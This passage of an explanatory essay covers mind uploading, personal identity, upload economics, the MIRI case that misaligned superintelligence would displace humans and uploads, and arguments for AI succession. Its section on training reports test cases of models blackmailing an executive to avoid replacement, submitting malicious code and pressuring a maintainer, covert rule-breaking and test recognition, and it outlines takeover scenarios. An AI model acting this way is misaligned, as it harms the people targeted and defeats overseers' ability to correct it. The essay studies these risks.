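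If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, it seems he could also survive it over an hour or a few seconds. Replacing his whole brain at once, a form of destructive uploading, then seems a short step further, but the argument may fail there. When doctors replace neurons one at a time, each new part works alongside the old ones and Dave's stream of consciousness never stops. Sudden replacement has no such stages. Similarly, replacing a ship's planks one by one leaves the same ship, while building an exact duplicate produces a new one.

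The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that destructive uploading would make a person jump from one place to another without passing through the points between, which objects don't do. Chalmers replies that a university can move this way, by decree. Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, doctors could duplicate the stream by uploading one person to two places. Chalmers answers that the new parts stay connected to the old brain throughout, so two sets of them would form a single system unless somebody later separated them, which would be another case of division.

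Chalmers is fairly confident that people could survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking they could survive destructive uploading too, but would hesitate before trying it. Other philosophers are divided over teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

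### Parfit's view that identity is not what matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this question was the wrong one to worry about. In *A Response* (1987), he imagined meeting his own replica shortly before his death. The replica promises to look after Parfit's children and write the book he has planned. Parfit agreed that the replica was somebody else, but he thought the prospect was about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would find it only a small consolation. He argued that the rational thing to care about is the continuity of memory, character and intention that normally holds a life together, all of which the replica would provide.

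*Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* gives part of his reasoning, using a range of imaginary operations that replace from 1 to 100 per cent of a person's cells with exact duplicates. The patient clearly survives the 1 per cent operation, but most people would say that after the 100 per cent operation he has died and left a replica. If there were a definite answer in every case, then at some percentage a few more cells would make the difference between life and death, and nobody could ever discover what that percentage was.

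Parfit concluded that whether the patient survives is an "empty question" in the middle of the range. He compared it to asking whether people who start a club with the same name and rules as a defunct one have revived the old club or founded a new one. We can know everything that happened and still choose either description.

Parfit admitted that this is hard to believe about oneself, and that his ordinary belief returned whenever he forgot the arguments. His view also implies that ordinary survival is no better than leaving a replica, and he thought that people who grasped this would care less about their own futures. Would-be uploads who accepted his view would therefore have less reason to want a thousand more years.

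A person can also agree that identity is not what matters and still refuse to upload. As Parfit (1993) noted, the philosopher Peter Unger held that what matters is the continued existence of enough of one's brain, which an upload would not have.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

An upload could act like Dave and say it loved his children while feeling nothing. In that case it would hardly matter whether it counted as Dave. But even a conscious upload might not be Dave, since an identical twin is also conscious and is someone else.

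Chalmers thinks an upload would be conscious, and he also uses gradual replacement to argue for this. If the new parts do exactly what the old ones did, the patient will behave normally throughout and say that he feels normal. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component would take him from full experience to none. If it faded, he might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds both possibilities too strange to take seriously, so he concludes that consciousness would remain.

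Consciousness would then depend on how a system's parts interact, not on what they are made of. Chalmers thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness, just as a simulated computer is a real computer, even though a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

His argument assumes that circuits can duplicate everything relevant that a neuron does, and that a person could not be so badly wrong about his own experience. Agar is less sure, and compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies the names she forgets. If the assistant worked unnoticed inside her head and took over every task she could no longer do, she would never find out that her mind was shrinking.

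Agar takes his doubts about machine consciousness from John Searle, who imagined himself answering Chinese messages by looking up the symbols in an English rule book. Searle could give perfect replies without understanding them, and he thought the same was true of computers. Belrose (2026) argues in *AIs are not people* that software that can be copied, reset and restored can't be conscious, because conscious life changes irreversibly. On this view, the backups that make uploading attractive are a sign that the upload isn't conscious. *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving and reviving people, reports that some researchers think an emulation would need brain-like hardware, with the same causal interactions between its parts as in a biological brain.

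The body may matter as well. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) asks whether a generic simulated body would be enough, or whether an upload would need the physical and chemical properties of its original body to keep its identity and memories. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that if consciousness depends on the body and its surroundings, engineers could simulate those too. Having to do so would make the project bigger, but it is not an objection to simulation in principle.

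Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median estimate of 90 per cent for the probability that conscious computers are possible in principle. A particular upload could still lack consciousness because its makers had left out something important, and asking it would not reveal this. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on brain preservation, pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, go on expressing enthusiasm.

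### Agar's wager

Agar asks what a person should do if she can't settle these questions. Uploading gives her a longer and richer life if it works and kills her if it fails. If she refuses, she keeps a good biological life either way. He argues that even someone who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think should refuse.

Let *p* be the chance that uploading works, *U* the value of life as an upload and *B* the value of the biological life she would give up. Uploading has the higher expected value only if

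*pU* > *B*, or equivalently *U* > *B*/*p*

When *p* is 0.8, the upload's life has to be worth 1.25 times the life she gives up. The table applies this to invented cases, measuring value in good years.

| Person | Good life left if she refuses | Good life as an upload that would justify the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with an ordinary lifespan | 40 years | more than 50 years |
| Healthy, with medicine that stops ageing | 1,000 years | more than 1,250 years |
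| Dying of cancer | 6 months | more than 7.5 months |
| Unable to afford food | 1 month | more than about 5 weeks |
| The same person with a secure income | 40 years | more than 50 years |

If uploading carries a 20 per cent risk of death, a healthy person with 40 years left would need a successful upload to give her 50 years to break even on expected lifespan. Uploading promises near immortality, so the risk alone does not make it irrational for her. To show that it is irrational, Agar needs two further claims. One is that medicine will probably stop ageing before anyone can upload, so a healthy person would be risking a thousand years of life rather than 40.

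The other is that the extra benefits would not mean much to her. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the average winnings are the same. She could have most of what she wants, such as health, long life and a talent for languages, with her brain intact. A vastly more intelligent version of her might not even care about her children.

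Neil Levy (2011) objected that many ordinary actions might lead to death, so a rule against all of them is implausible. According to the philosopher John Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters but still thought it was large enough, because reasonable people with the same evidence disagree about whether computers can think. In an earlier post for IEET, a technology ethics institute, Danaher explains Levy's other main criticism, which is that the value of a prize depends on what one already has. A multimillionaire may not care about another $1 million but may be tempted by $150 million. Similarly, someone with a thousand healthy years ahead of her might want to do things that only an upload can do.

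Doubts about identity strengthen Agar's case. If the healthy person is 80 per cent sure that the upload would be conscious, and 70 per cent sure that a conscious upload would be her, *p* falls to 0.56 and she needs 71 good years instead of 50. Gradual replacement is still a gamble, but she can stop partway through. Agar expects people to accept chips for peripheral jobs such as processing visual information, and to refuse them for the thinking they consider essential to their conscious experience.

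Agar agrees that uploading could be rational for a dying person, who has little to lose. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* goes further and describes a future in which our grandchildren ask in disbelief why we rejected brain preservation and uploading. Chalmers mentions the more cautious option of having one's brain frozen after death in the hope that doctors can later revive it and upload it gradually. Nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough information.

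A successful upload may be more dangerous to a dying person than a failed one. Hanson warned that a thief with one copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. That would be worse than death, so a dying person might care more about the computer's security than about philosophical questions about uploading.

The arithmetic also favours uploading for someone who can't afford food. But $15,000 a year might give her another 40 years of life, which no payment can do for the cancer patient. She would then be in the same position as the healthy person, whom Agar advises not to upload.

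### What uploading would do for income

Uploading would cut the hungry person's bills, but it probably wouldn't get her a paid job. In Hanson's scenario, employers fill most jobs with copies of about 1,000 people. If a billion people uploaded, about one in a million would be among those copied. The rest would have no work, even if AI never undercut the copied workers.

An ordinary upload would therefore have to live on capital or public payments, as a retired human does, though it would need much less. Suppose a biological human needs $15,000 a year and an upload needs $1,000 for hardware and power. At a 4 per cent return, the human must own $375,000 and the upload $25,000. Uploading could rescue somebody whose savings fell between those two amounts, but a person with no savings can't pay $1,000 a year either. She might not be able to upload at all, because someone has to pay for the scan,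 and investors would not expect her copies to repay a loan.

An upload short of money would have options that humans lack. It could run at a tenth of the speed for perhaps a tenth of the cost, or stop and leave its savings to grow. But a slow upload would lose its advantage in keeping up with events, and a stopped one would depend on someone choosing to restart it. A copy that ran out of money would lose both its brain and its home, which Hanson calls being "evicted".

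Merging with machines has the same limitation. Hanson expected people with electronic add-ons to be very productive as long as their brains did something machines could not. Once a machine can do the whole job, an employer can rent the machine alone.

### Whether people could refuse

Some people, such as the MIT neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper, would not want to upload even if they were sure it worked. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, she says that she is her body as much as her thoughts, and that she values her connection to nature and to other people. She could act on those values if she had a secure income, but if the alternative were starvation, she could refuse only in the sense that a man with hungry children can turn down a dangerous job. However attractive uploading may be, how freely people choose it depends on what happens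 to those who refuse.

Governments might have a financial reason to encourage uploading. At the costs assumed above, supporting a million biological people costs $15 billion a year, compared with $1 billion for a million uploads. A government could offer free scans and let ordinary pensions fall behind prices, without ordering anybody to upload. If the uploads were not conscious, this policy would have killed a million people. The government might never discover its mistake, because the uploads would go on saying that they were happy.

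Friends and relatives would add to the pressure. Chalmers predicts that few people will seriously doubt that someone with a partly replaced brain is conscious once they know such people and see them behave normally. Agar thinks that being convincing proves nothing, and gives the example of a subprime lender who persuades home buyers that they can afford the mortgage.

People who refused to upload might also lose their political influence. Agar sees little chance of a stable social agreement between biological humans, whose abilities would change slowly if at all, and uploads, whose abilities would grow at an increasing rate. He contrasts this with the view of James Hughes, who thinks a democracy could treat all persons equally despite great differences in power. But uploading would not guarantee influence, since an upload with no job, running slowly to save money, might have no more say than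 a biological pensioner.

Moravec's plan would put pressure on people to stay human, since only those who did could live on Earth and draw the pension. That protects people who refuse to upload, but it would force a dying woman to choose between uploading and staying with her family. A government could instead pay every original person the same income, whether or not they uploaded and however many copies they made, and set it high enough to support a biological life. Uploads would have more money left over, which would tempt some people, but nobody would have to upload to afford food.

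## The argument that AI would displace or destroy humans and uploads alike

Governments can guarantee people an income, and courts can protect shareholders' dividends, only while humans or uploads control those institutions. Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, could take that control away, and uploading would then not protect anyone.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the strongest recent statement of the danger. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans at everything. The book is about biological humans, but its argument also applies to uploads with only small changes.

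1. Developers will build AI far more capable than any human or upload.
2. Its goals will not reliably include the welfare of either.
3. Humans and uploads both use matter, energy and computers that it could use for something else.
4. Nobody could stop it.
5. So it would probably displace or destroy both.

### How the argument works

MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, defends each step. It argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. The program AlphaGo Zero, for example, went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. Engineers can also make a network larger by connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be.

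The doubt about an AI's goals arises because many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped them leave descendants until people invented junk food. Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence of an AI's goals, because an AI with unintended goals would have a reason to behave well until it could take power.

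Such an AI would not need to hate people to destroy them, since more energy and materials would help with almost any goal and being switched off would get in the way. MIRI thinks an AI building factories at an exponential rate might make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste and heat alone. People could also threaten the AI by building a second superintelligence with different goals. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

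To explain why nobody could stop an advanced AI, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans. In one week they would do about 192 years' worth of thinking. Their technology would advance more slowly than their thinking because experiments would still take time, but they could plan each experiment carefully. MIRI expects a conflict between them and humanity to resemble a modern army fighting an eleventh-century one.

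### Why uploading is no refuge

An upload would not be limited by the speed of neurons and could think as fast as an AI running on the same chips. But it would still have a brain design that evolved in an animal, which had to find food, keep its balance and grow from a single cell. Engineers building an AI for legal work can leave out most of the features that serve those needs.

Suppose the hardware to run one uploaded lawyer rents for $1,000 a year, and the same hardware could run ten AI lawyers who are just as good. Competition would push the price of a year's legal work down to $100, so an uploaded lawyer would earn $100 and owe $1,000 for hardware. Uploads would already have pushed human lawyers' pay below their living costs in the same way, but humans don't have to rent the hardware their minds run on.

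This is one of the ways Hanson himself expected the upload era to end. In *The Age of Em*, he adds that the uploads' economy would double many times before then, so uploads would have more subjective time to save than human workers had.

Savings would keep an upload running only as long as the AI respected property. If it did not, an upload would be easier to destroy than a human, because the AI could delete it without physical force, by sending one instruction to a computer it may already control. The AI would also have an immediate use for the computer the upload ran on. Backups protect an upload against accidents and ordinary thieves, but they would be little help if the AI controlled most of the world's computers, because a backup does nothing until somebody loads it onto one.

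A passage in *AI rights for human safety* reaches the same conclusion from efficiency alone. For any particular task, some other algorithm will probably be more efficient than an uploaded human, so competition would not preserve biological or uploaded humans, and they could survive only through benevolence.

An AI might even upload people itself. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that cares slightly about humanity but doesn't want to spare much matter for it. It digitises everyone's brain, puts the uploads in a simulated world and leaves them alone. The first uploads to master that world then rule the others until the stars die out. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is an example of how slight goodwill could go wrong, not a prediction.

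### Losing consciousness by degrees

People could also disappear without anyone building a hostile AI. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, describes a slower route that begins with ordinary uploads competing for work. He supposes that researchers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds.

An upload who rarely does her accounts might stop maintaining her own arithmetic and rent an arithmetic module when needed. Later she might rent a language module to put her thoughts into words, and then an executive module to examine her goals and manage her affairs. Each step saves money, so uploads who insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose out to those who don't. The economy may end up consisting of modules that trade with one another, none of them conscious.

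Bostrom compares these systems to companies and states. A company is complex and pursues goals, but most people think only its employees feel anything. If unconscious modules replaced every employee, the company could keep making money, but he writes that "there would be nobody there to benefit from it." He thinks it would be a disaster for unconscious machines to replace biological humans, but he does not object to replacement by machines as such.

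In his second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery. People may have evolved to dance, joke and make music partly because these activities showed potential mates and allies that they were healthy and clever. Uploads would not need mates to reproduce, and they could prove their abilities with less effort by letting an auditor inspect their minds, much as a bank today checks a borrower's accounts instead of judging his wealth by his watch.

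A small difference in efficiency would be enough. Suppose two groups of uploads start out equal in number. One grows by 10 per cent with each round of copying, while the other spends a little on music and friendship and grows by 9 per cent. After 500 rounds, the ratio between them is

(1.10 / 1.09)^500 ≈ 96

so the music lovers make up about 1 per cent of the total. They have not died out, and there are far more of them than at the start, provided there are enough resources for both groups. Bostrom distinguishes between these two ways of being outcompeted, but he thinks that even a falling share would be a disaster, because the other group would use up resources that could have supported better lives. An upload who mainly wants to survive would see a great difference between the two. Her survival would depend on whether the larger group left the smaller one's property alone, which Bostrom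 doubts.

The scenario with modules also assumes that minds can easily be split into separate parts. Hanson thinks they are too complex for that, and that uploads would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity. Bostrom concedes that a language module might have to fit the executive module so closely that only complete, roughly human minds work well. Modern AI gives some support to the idea that abilities are hard to separate, since a single large network can draft contracts, write programs and do arithmetic. But a general-purpose mind that outcompetes uploads need not be conscious either.

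### A single authority and its dangers

Bostrom thinks uploads could not prevent such minds from arising, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. A better method would be to change which minds prosper, for instance by taxing outsourcing and using the money to subsidise minds that are conscious and enjoy their lives.

A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually lose its influence or drop the policy. Bostrom concludes that the policy would require a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine. The singleton would also have to control copying, because a programme that guaranteed an income to every upload and allowed unlimited copies would soon go bankrupt,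 however fast the economy grew.

Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive singleton might last for ever, since there would be no other country to flee to and no rival to overthrow it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people to the top, and that a single accident or successful attack could make the whole system collapse. Nuclear-armed states might also strike first if they thought a rival was about to gain permanent control.

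Bostrom aims to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to keep producing things people value. He does not claim that his scenarios will happen by default, or that governments should start building a singleton. A misaligned superintelligence that defeated all its rivals would also be a singleton, so the remedy does not by itself rule out the danger from misaligned AI.

### Whether training gives AI the right goals

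The claim that AI will greatly surpass people looks stronger each year, though the timing is uncertain. Evidence about AI's goals is more direct, because researchers can test whether models do what their makers intended.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies simulated office jobs. In one test, a model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and models from other companies often did the same. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and knew of no such case outside a test.

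A less artificial incident occurred in July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and some safeguards were switched off; the institute says no harm resulted. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent in replays. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

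Training can reduce such behaviour. OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained the model o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests.

It is harder to predict how far training carries over to new situations. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to write insecure code without telling the user. In unrelated conversations, it then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effects of good training can also carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues taught older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on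 a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

These results support the view that current methods are unreliable, but they don't show that any model has a lasting goal of its own or that the methods can't improve. Developers discovered the problems in models they could still retrain, whereas MIRI mainly worries about a model too powerful to correct.

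This worry makes the argument hard to test. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win, years of good behaviour would be only weak evidence of safety. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one of several critiques of the book listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. The complaint is partly fair. But an AI could have a reason to hide its goals even if that is inconvenient for researchers, and MIRI expects weaker models to hide theirs badly, so the many failures in tests fit its view.

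It also matters how closely developers must match an AI's values to human ones. If Anyone Builds It warns that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent nice. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might make people repeat the same perfect day for ever. But an AI might be safe without sharing human values at all, if it reliably let people correct it and refused to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that accepting correction matters more in practice than having perfect values. They think this willingness would be hard to preserve as an AI became more capable, because changing an AI's goals usually makes the original goals harder to achieve.

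Developers don't seem well prepared for either task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, gave seven companies for their plans to deal with extreme risks. The best grade was a D, and five of the seven failed.

### When trade is cheaper than conflict

Comparative advantage gives even a vastly superior AI something to gain from trading with people. But as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, nobody has to trade for what they can simply take. Let *V* be the value to the AI of seizing everything people have, *T* the value of trading with them peacefully, and *L* what it would lose in a failed attempt. If it cares only about the average result, it will attack when its chance of success, *p*, is high enough that

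*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *T*, or equivalently *p* > (*T* + *L*) / (*V* + *L*)

Suppose that seizing everything is worth 100 and peaceful trade is worth 1.

| Loss if the attack fails | Attack pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

Doubling the value of trade would raise the middle figure only from 34 to 35 per cent. So people are safe mainly because an attacker would probably fail or lose a great deal, and trade adds very little to their safety. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes the same point with the example of an AI that would try to take a person's belongings even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success.

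Trade would offer more protection if the AI needed people to keep producing something. A robber can take this year's harvest but not next year's, so he has a reason to leave the farmer alive and even to pay him. Under full automation, though, the AI could do that work itself. MIRI compares people to the horses that cars replaced. An upload would have even less bargaining power than a farmer, because whoever controlled its computer could make copies and restart them until one cooperated.

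This argument does not apply to an AI that cares about people even slightly. Some people hope that such an AI would spare the Earth because it would give up so little by doing so.

### A world with many AIs

Other AIs might help humans stop a superintelligence. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) contrasts a future dominated by one AI with one in which many AIs have roughly equal power, and considers the second more likely. Extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and the leading developers are closely matched, so an AI that was improving itself might not get far ahead before others caught up. If one started to pull ahead, the rest could form a coalition against it. Hanson likewise thinks it very unlikely that AI would suddenly take over the world from one small place.

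Having many AIs would give people time to learn from failures, and some of the AIs might be on their side. But a balance of power mainly protects those strong enough to affect it. Rival AIs could agree to respect one another's territory and still divide up what belonged to humans and uploads. An AI could also make a million copies of itself, and checks and balances work among people partly because no politician can do that.

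Competition among many AIs would also bring back the problem Bostrom described. Millidge lists the erosion of values through competition as a risk of having many AIs. A single dominant AI would remove that competition but leave everyone dependent on its goals, so neither arrangement is safe without some success at alignment.

Even aligned AI might not be safe. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily. An AI that did what its user wanted could help a murderous user, and this would become more likely as more people had one. Nielsen thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find the idea of AI escaping control implausible. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions need people less, would not require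 a disobedient AI either.

A Lawfare review of the book calls its central claim unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The last question may matter most, because smaller disasters could persuade governments to act, or weaker AIs could help researchers align stronger ones. MIRI rejects the idea of relying on weaker AIs because researchers could not verify those AIs' own goals.

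### How likely, and how soon

Even if every step in the argument is plausible, the conclusion is less likely than any one of them. Take someone who thinks that developers have a 90 per cent chance of building a superintelligence. If they do, she gives a 50 per cent chance that its goals will leave out human welfare, then 80 per cent that it will want what people use, and 70 per cent that nobody will stop it. The chance of disaster is

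0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25

If she changed the figure for bad goals to 10 per cent, the answer would fall to 5 per cent, while a figure of 95 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent. People who disagree only about alignment can therefore reach estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of almost ten.

The argument also includes no timeline. MIRI would not rule out AI surpassing every human within a year or two of its 2025 document and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades, but that forecast is separate from the argument. Someone could accept all four premises and still expect to need a wage, a pension or shares for the next thirty years.

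Published estimates of the danger vary even more than this example. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting world events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. MIRI gives its own leaders' estimate alongside older ones from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence when he gave his. The most recent estimate, reported in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter in September 2026, is from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

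| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| AI specialists in the same tournament (median) | 2022 | 3% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent loss of power |
| Leike | August 2023 | 10% to 90% | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
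| Hinton | April 2024 | More than 50% | Existential threat from AI |
| MIRI's research leaders | 2025 | Upward of 90% | Extinction, unless governments soon take aggressive action |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction within ten years |

The figures are not directly comparable. MIRI's is the chance if governments fail to act, while the tournament's participants estimated the overall chance. Hinton has also said that 10 per cent within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, so even one person's answer can change a lot with the question. The survey and the tournament are better guides to general opinion than statements by a few prominent people, but both are more than three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

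No one has a track record of predicting extinction, so even a large survey measures opinion more than risk. The estimates show that serious concern extends well beyond MIRI and includes people who build AI systems. None of the estimates covers uploads separately, but anyone who expects misaligned AI to kill humans has little reason to think uploads would be more likely to survive.

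## The view that replacement could be a good outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the loss of humanity to AI as a catastrophe, but some people who expect machines to take over view the prospect more favorably because they think the machines might deserve to. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a meeting of such people in New York in September 2025, attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher from one of the large AI companies said he would accept a future without humans. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AI because AI has learned from human writing.

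### What the advocates endorse

Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children. When a journalist suggested in 1995 that robots would bring about our demise, he replied that they would be "a continuation of us", and that a new generation of children does not make the previous one extinct. According to Charles Platt's *Superhumanism*, Moravec wanted people to choose robots freely, one purchase at a time. But he also expected robots in space to want the Earth eventually, and thought humanity would not last long after that. He predicted that the takeover would be "swift and painless", and that the machines might later re-create their ancestors in a simulation. He wasn't recommending an attack on anybody, but he didn't see the prospect of a takeover as a reason to stop building the machines. His comparison with children is weakest on this point, because children don't usually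 displace their living parents.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error), told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 podcast that succession to AI or to technologically augmented humans is inevitable. He said people could choose to see AIs as "our offspring" and celebrate their achievements. He accepted that some outcomes would be bad, and wanted change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He was less guarded in a talk at the National University of Singapore, reported in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge*, where he called the outcome an "unalloyed good". He thought superintelligent agents were still several decades away.

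Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York meeting, looks for a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that people would want it to take humanity's place. He told his audience that it would be a mistake to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, which may not be the best one available. He endorses replacement only by a worthy successor, which rules out an unconscious AI that killed everyone. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview with Koetsier, he set out a grid of futures that people might prefer. At one end are those who would forbid anything that goes beyond humanity, including brain implants.

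Hanson argues that our distant descendants will seem strange to us whatever they are made of. According to *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a critic's account of his views, he expects AIs to start out somewhat human-like and grow stranger with time, as biological descendants would. In 1994 he warned of a "marginalized lineage" of people who did not become much-copied uploads. Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* describes another of Hanson's worries, that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once kept civilisations robust. Hanson does not excuse murder or theft by AIs, but he denies that AIs are more likely than future humans to commit them.

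### Four separate claims

People who talk about succession often move between four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim about replacement | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| It is inevitable | Nobody could prevent it, however hard they tried |
| It is permissible | It would not wrong the people it affects |
| It is better than the alternatives | It would be better than a future with humans only, and better than one with both humans and machines |
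| It should be hastened | Waiting would lose more than it gained |

Sutton argues that replacement is inevitable because no authority can get everyone to agree on how to run the world, researchers will eventually understand intelligence, they will then build superintelligence, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Even if all four claims are true, they show that humans would lose power, not that they would die out. Chimpanzees have far less power than humans and still exist, although people have taken much of their forest.

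Even if replacement were inevitable, that would not make it good or permissible, just as murder is wrong even though everyone eventually dies. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton nevertheless says that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Even someone who thinks replacement would be wonderful has little reason to hurry. If the successors' civilisation could last a billion years, a century spent learning how to make them conscious and decent would take up a ten-millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by one in a million. Moravec pointed out that a comet or an unstable Sun might one day destroy a species that had not changed itself. That is a reason to have successors eventually, but a century's delay adds very little to the danger.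 Waiting would mainly harm people alive now who hope that AI will cure them or let them upload.

### The argument from minds

The main argument that replacement could be better goes like this.

1. What matters morally about a being is its mind, and not the material the mind runs on.
2. Some future minds could have more of what matters than human minds do.
3. A future that contains more of what matters is better.
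4. So a future of such minds could be better than a future of biological humans.

Many people who fear AI accept the first premise. Bostrom, for example, wrote that the choice between neurons and silicon "seems to make no fundamental moral difference". The second premise is plausible too, since human brains did not evolve to be as happy or perceptive as possible. The number of minds may matter even more than their quality. An essay from the research group Forethought, which favours handing decisions to AIs that pursue the good, suggests that the choice could affect billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans.

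The third premise assumes that value can be added up, which some philosophers reject. Even if all three premises are true, they only compare a future of machine minds with a future of humans, and a future could contain both. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machine minds could leave the planet alone and still have almost all of the Sun's energy. Forethought's essay itself proposes a deal in which present human values govern nearby space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible.

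A contributor to the online debate *Alignment and succession* imagines an engineered forest whose wolves and bears never attack people. The contributor would be delighted to see such a forest but would not replace every forest on Earth with it, because variety has value. *Epistle to the Successor*, addressed to a future AI, adds that an AI about to turn planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now. It might discover a reason to want biological life after irreversibly destroying it. The value of better minds is therefore a much stronger reason to create them than to remove the existing ones.

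### Whether successors would have what matters

By Faggella's standard, a successor without experiences would have no value, however intelligent it was. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. If he is right, a highly intelligent successor could still lack experiences.

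Doubts about whether machines would be conscious are easy to dismiss when the potential value is very large. Suppose a machine civilisation would be worth 1,000 times as much as humanity's future if its members were conscious, and nothing if they weren't. With only a 1 per cent chance of consciousness, its expected value would still be ten times humanity's. Anyone who simply maximised expected value would then choose replacement, despite a 99 per cent chance of leaving a universe in which nobody felt anything. That risk seems a good reason to investigate consciousness first, or at least to preserve humanity.

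Conscious successors might still care about nothing that people have reason to value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's reply to this worry in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. In this reconstruction, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill and steal, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks neither is true, so he attributes the extra fear to arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

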